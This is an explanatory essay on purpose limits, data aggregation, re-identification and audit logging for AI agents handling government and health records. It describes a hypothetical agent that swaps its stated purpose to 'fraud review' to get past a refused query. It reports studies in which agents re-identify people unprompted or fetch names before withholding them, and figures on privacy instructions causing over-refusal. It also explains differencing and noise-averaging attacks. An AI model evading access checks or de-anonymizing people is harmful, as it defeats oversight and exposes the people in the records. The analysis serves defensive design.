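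The check takes very little computing time. Byun and colleagues give each purpose its own position in a string of ones and zeros, so the software can compare a request with both lists in two simple operations.

The tree sorts purposes without considering whose record is requested. A caseworker who looks up a noncitizen's immigration status to see whether he qualifies for benefits is doing an eligibility check, so the rule allows it. But to confirm his status, she sends his details to SAVE, which is run by the Department of Homeland Security, the department also responsible for deportations. The office's database can record that the request was for an eligibility check, but it can't control what the department does with the details afterward.

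#### LinkedIn's Data Guard

LinkedIn applies purpose rules to the data of more than a billion members. *Data Guard* (Tran, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's system, which lets a member allow LinkedIn to use her education for job recommendations but not for advertising. A job recommendation program that queries her profile then gets her degree, while an advertising program running the same query gets a blank.

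LinkedIn assigns a purpose to each service account, so programs don't state one with each query. The software directs the query to a version of the table that hides whatever that purpose doesn't cover. It can hide a whole row, a single field or one item in a list within a field. If a purpose inherits conflicting rules from two broader ones, the stricter rule applies.

Tran and colleagues report that Data Guard enforces more than 110 policies for over 50 purposes and protects more than 20,000 table accesses a day. In case studies of important applications, it increased computing time by an average of 13.2 percent. Product teams used to spend weeks writing their own compliance code, but with central policies the work takes two or three days.

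These figures counter the old objection that purpose rules are too slow or complicated for a large organization, but they don't measure how often someone used data for a purpose other than the one assigned to the account. Data Guard's most common policies also depend on members' privacy settings, which a program can look up. A benefits office's rules come mostly from statutes, which someone must first translate into policies.

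Even so, a benefits office could copy the basic arrangement. It would run its renewal agent under an account whose only purpose is "eligibility check" and use a separate account for fraud reviews. The token could still name the caseworker, so the office would know who was asking.

### When the stated purpose is false

A database can check the purpose a user states, but it can't observe the real one. A caseworker looking up a former partner will choose "eligibility check", just as a caseworker doing a real eligibility check would. Byun and colleagues wrote in 2004 that if users state their own purpose, privacy depends entirely on the users' trustworthiness.

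They suggested two other methods. An organization can assign a purpose to each program, as LinkedIn later did, although this works poorly for a program that does many things. Or the system can infer the purpose from circumstances. If an employee in the shipping department opens a customer's address in the shipping program during business hours, the purpose is probably shipping. This inference can be wrong, because a dishonest employee in that department can snoop during business hours too.

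#### Epic's suit against Health Gorilla

False claims about purpose are at the center of a lawsuit that the records company Epic and several health care providers filed in January 2026. The main defendant is Health Gorilla, a network through which companies exchange medical records. The plaintiffs claim that Health Gorilla allowed other companies to improperly obtain and profit from nearly 300,000 patient records, according to Healthcare Innovation's *In Stipulated Judgment, GuardDog Telehealth Admits Providing Patient Records to Law Firms* (2026).

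The plaintiffs say that these companies claimed to be treating the patients and then marketed the records to lawyers looking for people to join lawsuits. Wicklund (2026) reports that the complaint also describes shell companies, fake provider numbers and "junk data" that the defendants allegedly added to records to make it look as if they were giving care. If that is true, the scheme may have endangered patients' health as well as their privacy, since another doctor could rely on the false entries.

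One defendant, GuardDog Telehealth, acknowledged in a March court filing that it had falsely claimed to provide treatment in order to get records, MedCity News (2026) reports. The resulting judgment requires GuardDog to delete the records and permanently bars it from requesting more through the exchange, according to Bloomberg Law's *Guard Dog Telehealth Barred From Carequality System Access* (2026).

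The allegations against the others remain unproven. Health Gorilla "vehemently" denies them and says Epic is suing to limit competition, according to Fierce Healthcare's *GuardDog Telehealth, Epic reach agreement in ongoing fraud lawsuit over health records*. Health Gorilla has asked the court to dismiss the case, which The Sequoia Project's *Epic Systems Corporation v Health Gorilla* listed as pending in July 2026.

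GuardDog's admission alone shows how much depends on whether a request is labeled "treatment." Treatment requests are exempt from the minimum-necessary rule, so the claim that is checked least gives access to the most data. The law firm King & Spalding explains that the national exchange frameworks don't vet requests themselves. They leave it to network operators such as Health Gorilla to make sure that their members, who are also their customers, have a medical purpose.

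TechTarget's *Epic v. Health Gorilla* reports that each side accuses the other of endangering the exchange of health records. Both have a point. Hospitals will hesitate to share records if they can't trust the requests, but a network that demanded proof for each request could delay urgent care.

A network could avoid most of those delays by checking afterward. For each new customer, it could phone 100 randomly chosen patients whose records the customer had requested and ask whether the company had treated them. If 5 percent of the customer's requests were false, the sample would have a more than 99 percent chance of including at least one. Some patients won't answer, and others won't recognize the name of a laboratory that tested their blood, so the network would need to follow up before accusing anyone. But a company that had treated none of its supposed patients would be unlikely to pass.

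Agrawal and colleagues also planned a detector for queries that are unusual for their stated purpose. A clinic that requests thousands of charts but never books an appointment would stand out. The detector would be less useful against someone who looks up one neighbor.

### An agent that gives its own reasons

GuardDog made its false claims to get records it wanted. An AI agent can give a false purpose even if nobody intends to deceive. If a tool requires a stated purpose, the model will supply one, and language models easily write plausible reasons.

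Suppose the agent handling the Georgia renewal requests the father's medical evidence for an "eligibility check". The gateway refuses because nobody in the household is claiming a disability. The agent tries again with "fraud review", which covers medical evidence, and gets the file. The caseworker never suspected fraud, and the agent changed the stated purpose only to get the tool to work.

So the agent shouldn't supply the purpose. The office can fix the purpose to the account, as LinkedIn does, or take it from the list of renewals due. If neither is possible, the office can rely on the certificates that Zhu and Wang's software writes from the user's request.

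Some tasks legitimately change purpose partway through. An agent checking a renewal might notice the same pay stub in six unrelated applications, which is a good reason to start a fraud review. Zhu and Wang handle a similar problem by splitting the task. If a user asks the agent to find duplicate records and delete the one she approves, the first permission covers only finding and displaying them. The software issues permission to delete a record after she picks it. Likewise, the renewal agent should report the pay stubs and stop, and a fraud investigator should decide whether to open a review.

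Zhu and Wang also recommend limiting how many drafts an agent can submit for review, so that it can't wear down the people who approve them.

Even when an agent's stated purpose is true, someone must still decide how much to release. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Share No More Than the Request Requires*, propose software that finds the smallest part of a person's records that can answer a request. For example, a cardiologist's agent that asks about drug interactions would receive information about the patient's medicines but not notes from psychiatric sessions. The agent would first get a written answer, and the person who holds the records would have to approve the release of any original documents.

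Khanzadeh and colleagues have outlined this system but not tested it. It can't detect lies, but it would make them less useful, because someone who falsely claimed to be treating a patient would get one answer instead of a whole chart.

### The dispute over joining government data

Purpose rules make it harder for a government to combine the information its agencies hold about a person. In March 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified records with one another, so that they could find waste and fraud. Supporters see separate databases as costly and the result of historical accident, while critics see the separation as a protection that people relied on when they gave the government their information.

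The first argument for joining databases is that it could save money. The US Government Accountability Office has estimated that fraud costs the federal government between $233 billion and $521 billion a year. Not all of this is preventable, and the wide range shows how hard fraud is to measure, but preventing even a small share would save a lot of money. In a five-month trial, the Treasury Department compared its payments with Social Security's full list of deaths and stopped or recovered more than $31 million.

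PRIA's *DOJ Updates Privacy Rules to Fight Fraud Payments* summarizes a Justice Department plan for more matching of this kind. The department would share records with Do Not Pay, a Treasury system that checks for people and companies that shouldn't receive federal money. The plan covers anyone in the department's records who applies for or receives federal funds, including contractors and grant recipients. Checking before a payment is usually better for honest people too, because the government doesn't have to demand the money back years later.

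Combining records from different offices can also save people trouble. American schools already use SNAP records to give children free meals without a separate application, so their families don't have to prove their income twice.

Critics worry about function creep, the gradual spread of data or a system to uses that nobody proposed at the start. Social Security numbers are the classic example. The government created them in 1936 to track workers' earnings, and for decades the cards carried a notice that they were not for identification. Banks, hospitals and landlords now use the numbers to identify people.

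Purpose limits also help maintain trust. Someone who fears that a clinic will pass her address to the police may stay away even if she is seriously ill. Secrecy makes this worse because people can't object to sharing they don't know about. The ANAO found that Services Australia had published only 13 of its 32 data-matching protocols.

The two sides often argue about different things. Checking payments against death records requires only a yes or no on whether each recipient has died. With a combined database of everyone's earnings, addresses and medical claims, an agency could answer that question and thousands of others that no one has thought of yet.

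#### DOGE, Social Security and federal employees

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a team that President Trump set up in January 2025 to cut spending, sought access to many agencies' records. The government's main legal defense has been that DOGE staff fell under the Privacy Act's exception for agency employees who need records for their duties.

A federal judge in Maryland was not convinced by that defense and restricted DOGE's access to Social Security Administration records in March 2025. The Supreme Court lifted the restrictions in June 2025 while the case continued, in an emergency order that did not finally decide whether the access was legal.

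In January 2026 the government corrected what it had told the Maryland court, saying that DOGE staff had shared data through an outside server that the agency had not approved. One of them had also signed an agreement with an advocacy group that wanted to look for voter fraud, although the agency said it had not seen evidence that the group received Social Security data. The government's stated reason for giving DOGE access was to prevent improper benefit payments, which is a very different purpose from investigating elections.

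The judge has since allowed the plaintiffs to seek evidence on whether DOGE ignored her orders. She refused to withdraw that permission when the government objected, according to Law360's *Gov't Arg. For DOGE Access Stay Is 'Red Herring,' Judge Says*.

In the clearest ruling so far, Judge Denise Cote held in New York on October 20, 2026, that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) broke the Privacy Act when it gave DOGE broad access to federal workers' records. OPM disclosed millions of records, according to *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful* (Trujillo, 2026), a post from EFF, which represents the plaintiffs. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Judge* that the court said government lawyers had "barely" defended the access.

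Cote has yet to decide on a remedy. The government says no further relief is necessary (The Dispute Index, *OPM's DOGE data access broke the Privacy Act, judge rules*, 2026). The plaintiffs want DOGE staff to delete any copies they still have (Federal News Network, *OPM unlawfully let DOGE access sensitive federal employee data, judge rules*, 2026). Their request is reasonable, but the ruling came about 21 months after DOGE began its work, and a court can't easily find out what people copied or learned in that time. In a separate case in Washington, a judge has allowed a proposed class action over federal employees' data to proceed (Law360, *DOGE Data-Privacy Suit Survives Reconsideration Bid*).

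#### Medicaid and tax records in immigration enforcement

People give Medicaid their addresses to get health insurance. In 2025 the federal health department agreed to give Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) access to information on nearly 80 million people enrolled in the program. About 20 states sued, and that August a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the use of their residents' data for immigration enforcement.

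In December 2025 the same judge allowed part of the sharing to resume. He concluded that federal law clearly authorized ICE to get basic details such as addresses, dates of birth and immigration status, but kept the block on medical information. The decision fits the wording of the law, which gives immigration authorities broad rights to information about where noncitizens live. It does little to reassure patients who fear deportation, because ICE can still get the addresses it needs to find them.

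Tax law is stricter, requiring the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to keep returns confidential, including those of people in the country illegally, unless a specific exception applies. One exception lets the IRS give information to officials personally involved in a non-tax criminal investigation. The IRS and ICE relied on this exception for an agreement in April 2025. ICE then asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people, and the IRS supplied roughly 47,000.

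The exception seems to have been written for investigators with a particular suspect in mind, and ICE is unlikely to have been running 1.28 million criminal investigations. In November 2025 a federal judge in Washington halted the arrangement after finding that the IRS had not properly checked whether ICE's requests met the law's conditions, such as supplying the taxpayer's address. In February 2026, however, an appeals court declined to block the agreement in a separate case.

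The agreement could also cost the government money. Immigrants without legal status pay tens of billions of dollars in federal taxes each year. If people who owe a tenth of that stopped filing for fear of ICE, the Treasury would lose billions, far more than it recovered by checking for payments to the dead. That check carried no such risk because it gave living people no reason to avoid dealing with the government.

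For most fraud checks and renewals, asking each agency a narrow question is better than combining their databases. The tax office can confirm that a family's income is below the limit without sending the return, and Social Security can confirm that someone is alive. When investigators need full records, they can request them for a named case. AI agents strengthen the argument for keeping databases separate, because an agent can ask five agencies one question each in a few seconds. Each agency can apply its own rules on how its records may be used before it answers.

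## Aggregation and re-identification

Narrow questions limit what an agency reveals in each answer, but the answers add up. Five yes-or-no answers can sort people into as many as 32 groups, and 33 perfectly chosen questions could distinguish everyone on Earth. Aggregation means combining records or answers so that together they reveal more than each does alone. It is the purpose of some systems, such as OS Investigate, and an accidental result of others. If the records have no names, aggregation can lead to re-identification, which means finding out whose record it is.

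Re-identification usually depends on quasi-identifiers, which are details, such as a birth date, that narrow down who someone is without naming them. *A-COMPASS* (2026), a paper on analyzing anonymity, distinguishes these details from the sensitive facts that people want to protect. In its sample table, age and postal code are quasi-identifiers, and a household's yearly electricity use is the sensitive fact. The same detail can be both. The date of an operation is private medical information, but a colleague who remembers when the patient was on sick leave can use it to find the patient's record.

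### How few details it takes

In 2000 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated that ZIP code, sex and full date of birth were enough to single out 87 percent of the US population. Philippe Golle repeated the calculation in 2006 with newer census data and got 63 percent. Golle's figure is safer to quote, and it is still a majority of the population.

ZIP code, date of birth and sex can together single out most residents of an area, by a rough calculation. The 365 birthdays, about 80 birth years and two sexes make 58,400 combinations. If a ZIP code has 10,000 residents, each equally likely to have any combination, about 84 percent of them have one that no other resident shares. With 30,000 residents, the figure is about 60 percent.

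US health privacy rules take account of this. Under their Safe Harbor method, a hospital can share records once it has removed 18 kinds of identifier, provided it doesn't know that the rest could identify someone. According to zachevans's blog post *anonymous until it isnt*, nearly everyone uses this method instead of hiring a statistician to assess the risk. The hospital may keep the year of birth and, in most places, the first three digits of the ZIP code. In an area of 200,000 people, about 1,250 would share a given sex and birth year, so Sweeney's three facts are no longer enough to identify someone, though a medical record contains many other details.

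Luc Rocher and colleagues estimated in 2019 that 15 demographic attributes would correctly re-identify 99.98 percent of Americans in any dataset. The estimate assumes that the dataset includes all 15 and that the person searching already knows them, so it is a poor guide to how many people in a typical hospital file are at risk. More usefully, they showed how to estimate the chance that a match is right when a dataset covers only some of the population. That chance is often high, although agencies had argued that such a match might be a coincidence because the real person could be someone who was left out.

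### The Australian Medicare release

In August 2016 Australia's health department published the medical and pharmaceutical bills of a 10 percent sample of the population, about 2.9 million people, for 1984 to 2014. The department encrypted the ID numbers, removed some rare events and shifted dates by up to two weeks.

In *Health Data in an Open World* (2017), Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague report that they could reverse the encryption of doctors' ID numbers, after which the department took the data offline. They then showed that they could identify patients without decrypting anything, by comparing the bills with public information.

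Teague first looked for her own record. The data included 17,310 women born in the same year as her. Only 59 of them had also given birth in both of the years she did, and 23 of those lived in her state. None matched her children's exact birthdays, so she wasn't in the sample. If she had been, anyone who knew a few basic biographical facts about her could have read 30 years of her medical bills.

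The team then ran 43 searches using childbirths, sports injuries and operations reported in news stories and online biographies. Seven led to a single record, and the researchers thought three or four of those were probably right. Because only a tenth of Australians were in the data, even a perfect method would have found about four of the 43. Sampling therefore did little to protect the people whose records were included.

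Blurring the dates further would have reduced the re-identification risk only gradually. More than 55,000 mothers had a unique combination of birth year and childbirth dates. Shifting the dates by up to 28 days would have left 30,000 of them unique. Shifting them by up to 90 days would have left more than 9,000 unique and made the data of little use for studying pregnancy.

The government made the problem worse by publishing a second dataset, which gave monthly counts of each medical procedure for the whole population. The researchers found 4,919 procedures with a count of one, and a matching record in the sample had to belong to that one patient. The counts also helped them catch a false match. One record seemed to belong to a senator who had had tuberculosis, but the counts showed four tuberculosis tests for the right state, period and age group, and the record was someone else's. A mistake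 like this could attach one person's medical history to another person's name.

Officials played down the findings. According to *Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off* (2019), a later paper by the same team, the privacy commissioner's office reported that the patients were "not reasonably identifiable" under the law. The attorney general tried and failed to make re-identification a crime. Culnane and colleagues had objected that such a law would discourage researchers from reporting flaws but would not stop an insurer from quietly matching the bills to its own customers. Nearly 900,000 patients had a unique total of Medicare payments in 2014 alone.

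### What language models change

These searches took skill and patience, and they relied on data organized in tables. A language model can pick out the same kinds of clues from ordinary writing. Researchers measure how well this works by precision, the share of the system's identifications that are correct, and recall, the share of all identifiable people whom it identifies correctly. A system that names only one of 1,000 identifiable people, and names that person correctly, has perfect precision but very low recall.

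Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, studied users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed names and links from the forum profiles, then asked an agent with web access to identify each person. It correctly identified 226 of 338, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. In a larger test, language models tried to match LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000. In another, they tried to match two halves of each Reddit user's posts about movies.

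In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) revisited the classic case of the movie ratings that Netflix released without names. In the hardest version of their test, an agent had to find a person among 1,000 users from two of that person's ratings, which had errors added.

*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested 15 model setups on fictional interviews because nobody knows the right answers for truly anonymous text. A language model wrote the 822 interviews based on real people's public web pages.

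| Test | Correctly identified | Precision | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lermen and colleagues, forum users on the open web | 67% | 90% | None |
| Lermen and colleagues, LinkedIn to forum accounts | 45.1% | 99% | Older method: 0.1% |
| Lermen and colleagues, Reddit movie posts | 2.8% | 99% | Older method: 0% |
| Ko and colleagues, two Netflix ratings | GPT-5: 79.2%; Claude 4.5: 53.3% | Not given | Older method: 56.0–60.2% |
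| Wen and Li, fictional interviews | 47–48% for the five best setups | 89–97% for confident answers from six setups | Three models without web search: 15–28% |

The improvement is greatest for free text, where the older method hardly works. On the Netflix ratings, which are already structured, one agent beat the older method and the other did slightly worse.

Most of these figures probably overstate the risk to an average person. People who link their forum account to their real name aren't trying hard to hide, and Wen and Li chose people with public web pages. The risk also depends on how much someone writes. In the Reddit test, recall at 90 percent precision was 3.1 percent for users who had mentioned just one movie in both halves of their posts and 48.1 percent for those who had mentioned ten or more.

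Results from real interviews vary just as widely. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used an agent to link 6 of 24 redacted interviews with scientists (25 percent) to specific published work. The interviews came from a set of 1,250 that Anthropic had released. Wen and Li examined the whole set, which also covers other professions, and found 43 matches, or 3.4 percent. The rate may be higher for scientists because they are more likely than most people to publish detailed descriptions of their projects.

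A system with low average precision is still dangerous if its confidence ratings show which guesses are likely to be correct. In six of Wen and Li's setups, overall precision was only 18 to 45 percent, but it rose to 89 to 97 percent among answers the model rated as highly confident. Someone looking for any vulnerable person, rather than a particular one, could use only those answers.

#### Identifying people without being asked

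An agent may also re-identify someone while doing ordinary work. Ko and colleagues gave agents pairs of ten-person tables with only one person in common and asked routine questions, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 pointed out the matching person in 77 percent of cases and GPT-5 in 13 percent. In a benefits office, a manager might ask an agent to compare an anonymous health survey with the caseload, and the agent might add that one respondent looks like a particular client.

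An instruction to protect privacy cut Claude's unrequested matches to 7 percent, and Claude still completed 92 percent of tasks, down from 97. But when users asked about a named person, the same instruction made Claude refuse so often that it completed only 45 percent of tasks, down from 99.

An agent may also retrieve a person's name before refusing to reveal it. In Wen and Li's tests, privacy instructions reduced correct identifications from 75.1 to 21.6 percent, but in 37 percent of the responses that withheld the name, the agent had already retrieved it. Even when names were removed from the text beforehand, at least one model could still identify 85.3 percent of a sample of interviews that models had previously identified.

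### Do the results apply to official records?

The percentages don't carry over directly to hospital charts, because people on forums discuss their jobs, towns and hobbies in public, while a chart mostly contains facts that appear nowhere else. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) describes an earlier study that found little risk from language models for well-anonymized Swiss court decisions, with the caveat that this could change.

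The best evidence on health records comes from *Paradox of De-identification* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used standard software to remove identifiers from 222,949 clinical notes from 170,283 patients in a New York hospital system. They trained a small language model to guess six facts about each patient or note, including sex, neighborhood and type of insurance, then picked at random from the patients who fit those guesses. With the best version of the model, they picked the right patient 0.34 percent of the time, about 37 times as often as when they guessed the most common values instead (0.0091 percent).

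Jiang and colleagues go too far when they apply this rate to all US city dwellers and warn that more than 800,000 people could be exposed. An attacker using this method would be wrong more than 99 percent of the time and couldn't tell which guesses were right. But the researchers used a small model that couldn't search the web, and a modern agent would probably do better.

They also assumed that the attacker had a complete list of the hospital's patients. An outsider rarely has one, but an employee may, so official records are probably most at risk from insiders. A caseworker's agent with access to 40,000 named files wouldn't need the web to identify someone in an "anonymous" survey of the same clients. Ko and colleagues' paired tables are the closest test of this situation, but each has only ten people, too few to show how often re-identification would succeed on a real caseload.

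Agencies often limit the risk by setting a minimum group size. The agency that runs US Medicare hides any count of fewer than 11 patients, according to *PrivMeSA* (2026), a paper on medical AI agents. Ontario's privacy commissioner uses a nearly equivalent risk threshold of 0.09, or about one in 11.

*Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) proposes applying such a limit to each document before a hospital releases it. A simulated attacker draws up a shortlist that includes the real patient with, say, 95 percent confidence. If the shortlist has only three names, the hospital edits the document further or withholds it. This is better than assuming a document is safe because the names are gone, but a real attacker may know things the simulated one didn't.

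### Two harmless counts

Minimum group sizes also fail when someone can ask more than one question. Suppose a health portal hides every count under 10. An agent asks how many people in a small town are receiving treatment for opioid addiction, and the portal answers 12. The agent then asks for the same count excluding veterinarians, and the portal answers 11. The town has only one vet, so she must be in treatment. If the second answer had also been 12, the agent would have learned that she isn't.

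This is called differencing. Both answers are above the portal's limit, and both would pass the US Medicare rule as well.

An agent can still single someone out if the portal refuses to answer two questions whose groups differ by one person. Suppose a larger town also has one vet, and 31 people in treatment. The agent asks for the total, then for the number under 50 and the number aged 50 or over, leaving out vets both times. The last two answers are 14 and 16, which add up to 30, so the vet is the missing patient. No two of the three groups differ by just one person, so the rule doesn't block these questions. With more questions, there are soon too many combinations to check.

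An agent can re-identify someone without anyone planning it. Breaking a figure down by age, job and district will produce dozens of overlapping counts, and some of them may single out a person. Several agents can also reveal private information together. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) tested cases in which each agent's answer was harmless but the combined answers revealed something private. Agents that tried to infer the questioner's intent leaked less but did worse at ordinary tasks. Agents that consulted one another before answering struck a better balance between preventing leaks and doing those tasks well.

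### Differential privacy

Differential privacy counters differencing by adding random noise to every answer, so that any given answer is almost as likely whether or not a particular person is in the data. One person's record can change the probability of an answer by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε (epsilon) is a number that sets how strict the guarantee is. At an epsilon of 0.1, that factor is about 1.105, so including the vet makes any given answer at most 10.5 percent more likely.

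For a count, the portal can draw the noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls away on both sides. *Private Queries with Sigma-Counting* (2025) gives the scale of the noise for a simple count as 1/ε. At an epsilon of 0.1, the scale is 10 and the standard deviation is 10 × √2, or about 14. The portal might then answer 19 to the first question about the small town and 4 to the second, and the two answers together would reveal almost nothing about the vet.

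It also reveals almost nothing about the town. About one in seven answers to the first question would be below zero. But an error of 14 hardly matters for a state with 12,000 people in treatment. Differential privacy therefore works well for large groups and badly for small ones.

If the portal adds fresh noise to each answer, a user can remove most of it by asking the same question repeatedly and averaging the answers. Averaging 400 answers divides the standard deviation of the noise by 20, to about 0.7. Someone who already knew about the other 11 patients could then guess correctly about three times in four whether the vet was the twelfth. With 10,000 answers, they would almost always be right. Few people would type a question 10,000 times, but the agents that tried to get into the US Education Department's website sent it more than 200,000 requests in a day.

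The portal can save its first noisy answer to a question and repeat it. That stops an agent from averaging out the noise by asking the same question many times, but the agent can still get new noisy answers by rewording the question, for example by adding "born after 1900".

#### A budget for questions

A more reliable solution is to cap the total epsilon with a privacy budget. Epsilons add up, so 400 answers at 0.1 each use an epsilon of 40, which is too large for any real privacy guarantee. With a budget of 1, the portal can answer ten questions at 0.1 each and then has to stop. Starting a new budget every month doesn't undo what the old answers revealed, so data that rarely changes needs a long budget period.

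Agents make the privacy budget harder to manage because one request can set off many queries. Lahjouji and Colaco describe tracking the budget over a whole session as an open problem. They also describe an approach where the user says how accurate an answer must be and the software uses as little of the budget as it can. This would suit an agent that needs to know only whether a clinic has closer to 100 patients or 1,000.

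The budget also has to cover everyone who might pool their answers. If 200 caseworkers' agents each have a budget of 1, their combined total could reach 200. *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* (Burnat, 2026) analyzes a similar problem in document search, using a different kind of noise. There, the leak grows with the square root of the number of accounts. If each account has an epsilon of 1, ten accounts working together learn as much as one account with an epsilon of about 3.16, and 50 accounts reach about 7.07. These totals are lower than simple addition would give, but still far higher than the service promises.

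One careless agent can use up a shared budget. If it uses the month's budget on trivial questions, nobody can ask about an outbreak on the 20th. *Big Bird* (2025), a design for websites that query the same data, allows both individual budgets and a shared limit. A health department could do the same and keep part of the shared budget in reserve until a person releases it.

The US Census Bureau has already had to make this tradeoff. Castillo (2026) recalls in *Former Biden official* that after the 2010 census, the bureau found that its published statistics could be used to reconstruct records about real people. It adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census. Alabama sued, and some researchers complained that the noise this method adds would distort the figures for small places. Their concern was reasonable because small communities need accurate numbers as much as large ones do, but people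 in small communities are also the easiest to identify.

### Can a file of public facts be private?

Castillo, a former assistant secretary of commerce, worries about an agent that combines census data with property records, voter files and commercial data. Much of that information is already public, so the potential harm is not obvious.

The US Supreme Court considered a similar question in 1989, in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*. Journalists had asked the FBI for the criminal record of Charles Medico, whose family's company had allegedly won defense contracts with the help of a corrupt congressman. Most of the information in such a record is public somewhere, in a courthouse or a police station. The Court nevertheless ruled that the FBI didn't have to release the file. It reasoned that facts scattered across the country lose their "practical obscurity"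 once someone gathers them into one summary.

A natural objection to restricting compilations of public records is that if anyone may read about a conviction at a courthouse, it seems odd to call the same conviction private once it is in a compiled file. Restrictions may also mainly help people who can afford investigators, and they can protect the powerful. The Associated Press, for example, could show how often police misused databases only because it had gathered hundreds of scattered disciplinary records.

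The objection is right about individual facts, but a compiled file can also reveal things that none of its sources contain. Anyone may be able to see a parked car, a pharmacy's address and a weekly appointment, and together these suggest that someone is being treated for addiction. Practical obscurity protected people because finding them took hours of work, but Lermen and colleagues' agent did it for a few dollars per person, so investigating 10,000 people would cost $10,000 to $40,000.

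The 1989 ruling allowed the FBI to withhold the file from the public but did not stop the FBI from compiling it. The Court went further in 2018, holding in *Carpenter v. United States* that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's phone location records, partly because of how much such records reveal in combination. Neither case settles whether a police department's AI agent may join databases that the department already holds.

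Regulating who may compile a file, and for what purpose, seems more sensible than arguing about whether each fact in it is secret. A reporter can justify compiling a list of officers who misused a database because it concerns how they did their jobs. That justification doesn't apply to a police file on everyone who parks near a clinic.

### Choosing a remedy

The right protection depends mostly on what the user needs. For public statistics, a privacy budget is the best option because it limits what even a persistent agent can learn. It doesn't help a caseworker who needs one family's exact income.

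Researchers often need to analyze individual records but don't need to take copies. In a secure research environment, they work on a system that the agency controls, and staff check the results before releasing them. England's OpenSAFELY goes further by hiding the real patient records from researchers, who write their programs using dummy data. The programs then run on the real records. This would suit AI agents well, since they are good at writing programs and don't need to read the records to do it. Someone would still have to check the results for differencing, and faster agents would produce more results to check.

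Synthetic data consists of invented records that follow the general patterns of real ones. It is well suited to testing an agent or teaching someone to use a system. Rare cases are harder to handle, because a generator that reproduces them closely may copy a real patient, while smoothing them away makes the data useless for studying a rare disease. Differential privacy can limit the copying. An agency can then let agents query the synthetic records without limit, because further queries don't use any more of the privacy budget.

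The last option is to refuse to join the datasets. This gives the strongest protection against aggregation, and nothing is lost if a yes-or-no answer from each agency is enough. But some useful questions require a join. For example, studying whether a new drug sends people to the hospital requires linking prescriptions to admissions. In that case an agency could link only the fields the study needs, inside a secure environment, and delete the linked file when the study ends. A permanent combined database would make the next study easier, but it would also be available to every agent later connected to it.

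## Query logs and audits

An agency needs a way to find out later which records an agent opened, whether the agency links records for a study or lets the agent read them one family at a time. Hospitals already depend heavily on such checks. *Detecting inappropriate access to electronic health records using collaborative filtering* (Menon, Jiang and colleagues, 2013) describes a common arrangement in which some staff can open almost any record and reviewers look for misuse afterward. An expert has to examine each suspicious search, and by then the misuse may already have caused harm. Agents will add many more searches for the experts to sort through.

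### What an entry should hold

A log designed for human users can be very short. For each access, the University of Michigan's hospital records system logged only the time, the user, the patient and a code for the action (Fabbri and LeFevre, *Explanation-Based Auditing*, 2011). When an agent reads the records, a reviewer also needs to know which software chose the query, what task it was working on and where the information went.

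An entry for the wage check in the Georgia renewal might look like this, with invented details:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | October 14, 2026, 10:42:07 a.m. |
| User | Caseworker 2217 |
| Agent and version | Renewal agent 3.4 |
| Task | Renewal 58104, from the list of renewals due |
| Stated reason | Eligibility check, fixed by the agent's account |
| Exact query | Gross income, August and September 2026, household members 1 and 2 |
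| Records returned | Four monthly income records, two for each person |
| Rule applied | Renewal agents may read income and address for people on the case: allowed |
| Later use | Draft renewal at 10:43; nothing sent outside the office |

Query logs should record the agent's version because an update can suddenly change how the agent behaves. If version 3.4 asks for medical evidence in 2 percent of renewals and version 3.5 asks for it in 30 percent, the office should find out why.

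The log entry identifies the records returned as well as the query, because the same query could return different people next month. It omits the wages themselves, since including them would make the log a second copy of the case file. The agent drafts the renewal after it reads the wages, so that later use needs a separate entry that points back to this one. Refused requests also need entries. Otherwise, an agent that tried five tools to get around a block would look the same in the log as one that used a single permitted tool.

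*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a standard log entry with eight parts. It records the action the model proposed, the rules that checked it, any human approval, the action that actually ran, and what changed as a result. It also records the documents the agent had read, the versions of its software, and any other agent that gave it the task. The list of documents would help an investigator trace a prompt injection. For example, if an agent read a pay stub and then asked for another family's file, the investigator would know to check the pay stub for injected instructions.

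Researchers disagree about whether to log the model's written reasoning as well. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because it varies between models, raises privacy concerns and may be covered by a provider's ban on storing it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends keeping it, including the plans the agent rejected. The reasoning could help explain a strange search, but it may not be the real cause, and it may repeat a diagnosis in plain words. An office could reasonably keep the reasoning for a few weeks in a separate store that only investigators can open.

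Separate fields also make a log much easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted failures in simulated logs and searched for the rule check that applied to a destructive command. A text search returned 79 entries, including the correct one, while a search by field returned only the correct entry. They wrote both the failures and the searches themselves. They also compared their format with a very basic log, so the gap would be smaller against a good commercial product.

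### Showing that nobody changed the log

According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents write their logs to a simple file that a malicious tool can overwrite. A hash chain makes such changes visible. A hash is a short string that software calculates from a piece of data, and changing even one character of the data produces a completely different string. In the version that *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes, each entry's hash covers the entry and the hash before it:

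hash 3 = H(entry 3 + hash 2)

If an insider changes the caseworker's number in entry 3, the entry no longer matches its hash. He can calculate a new hash 3, but then hash 4 is wrong, because it covered the old one. He would have to recalculate every later hash, which someone who controls the whole log can do quickly. The office therefore has to keep a copy of the latest hash where he can't reach it. It could send one to the state auditor every hour, and if someone later changed an entry covered by that hash, the recalculated hash wouldn't match the auditor's copy.

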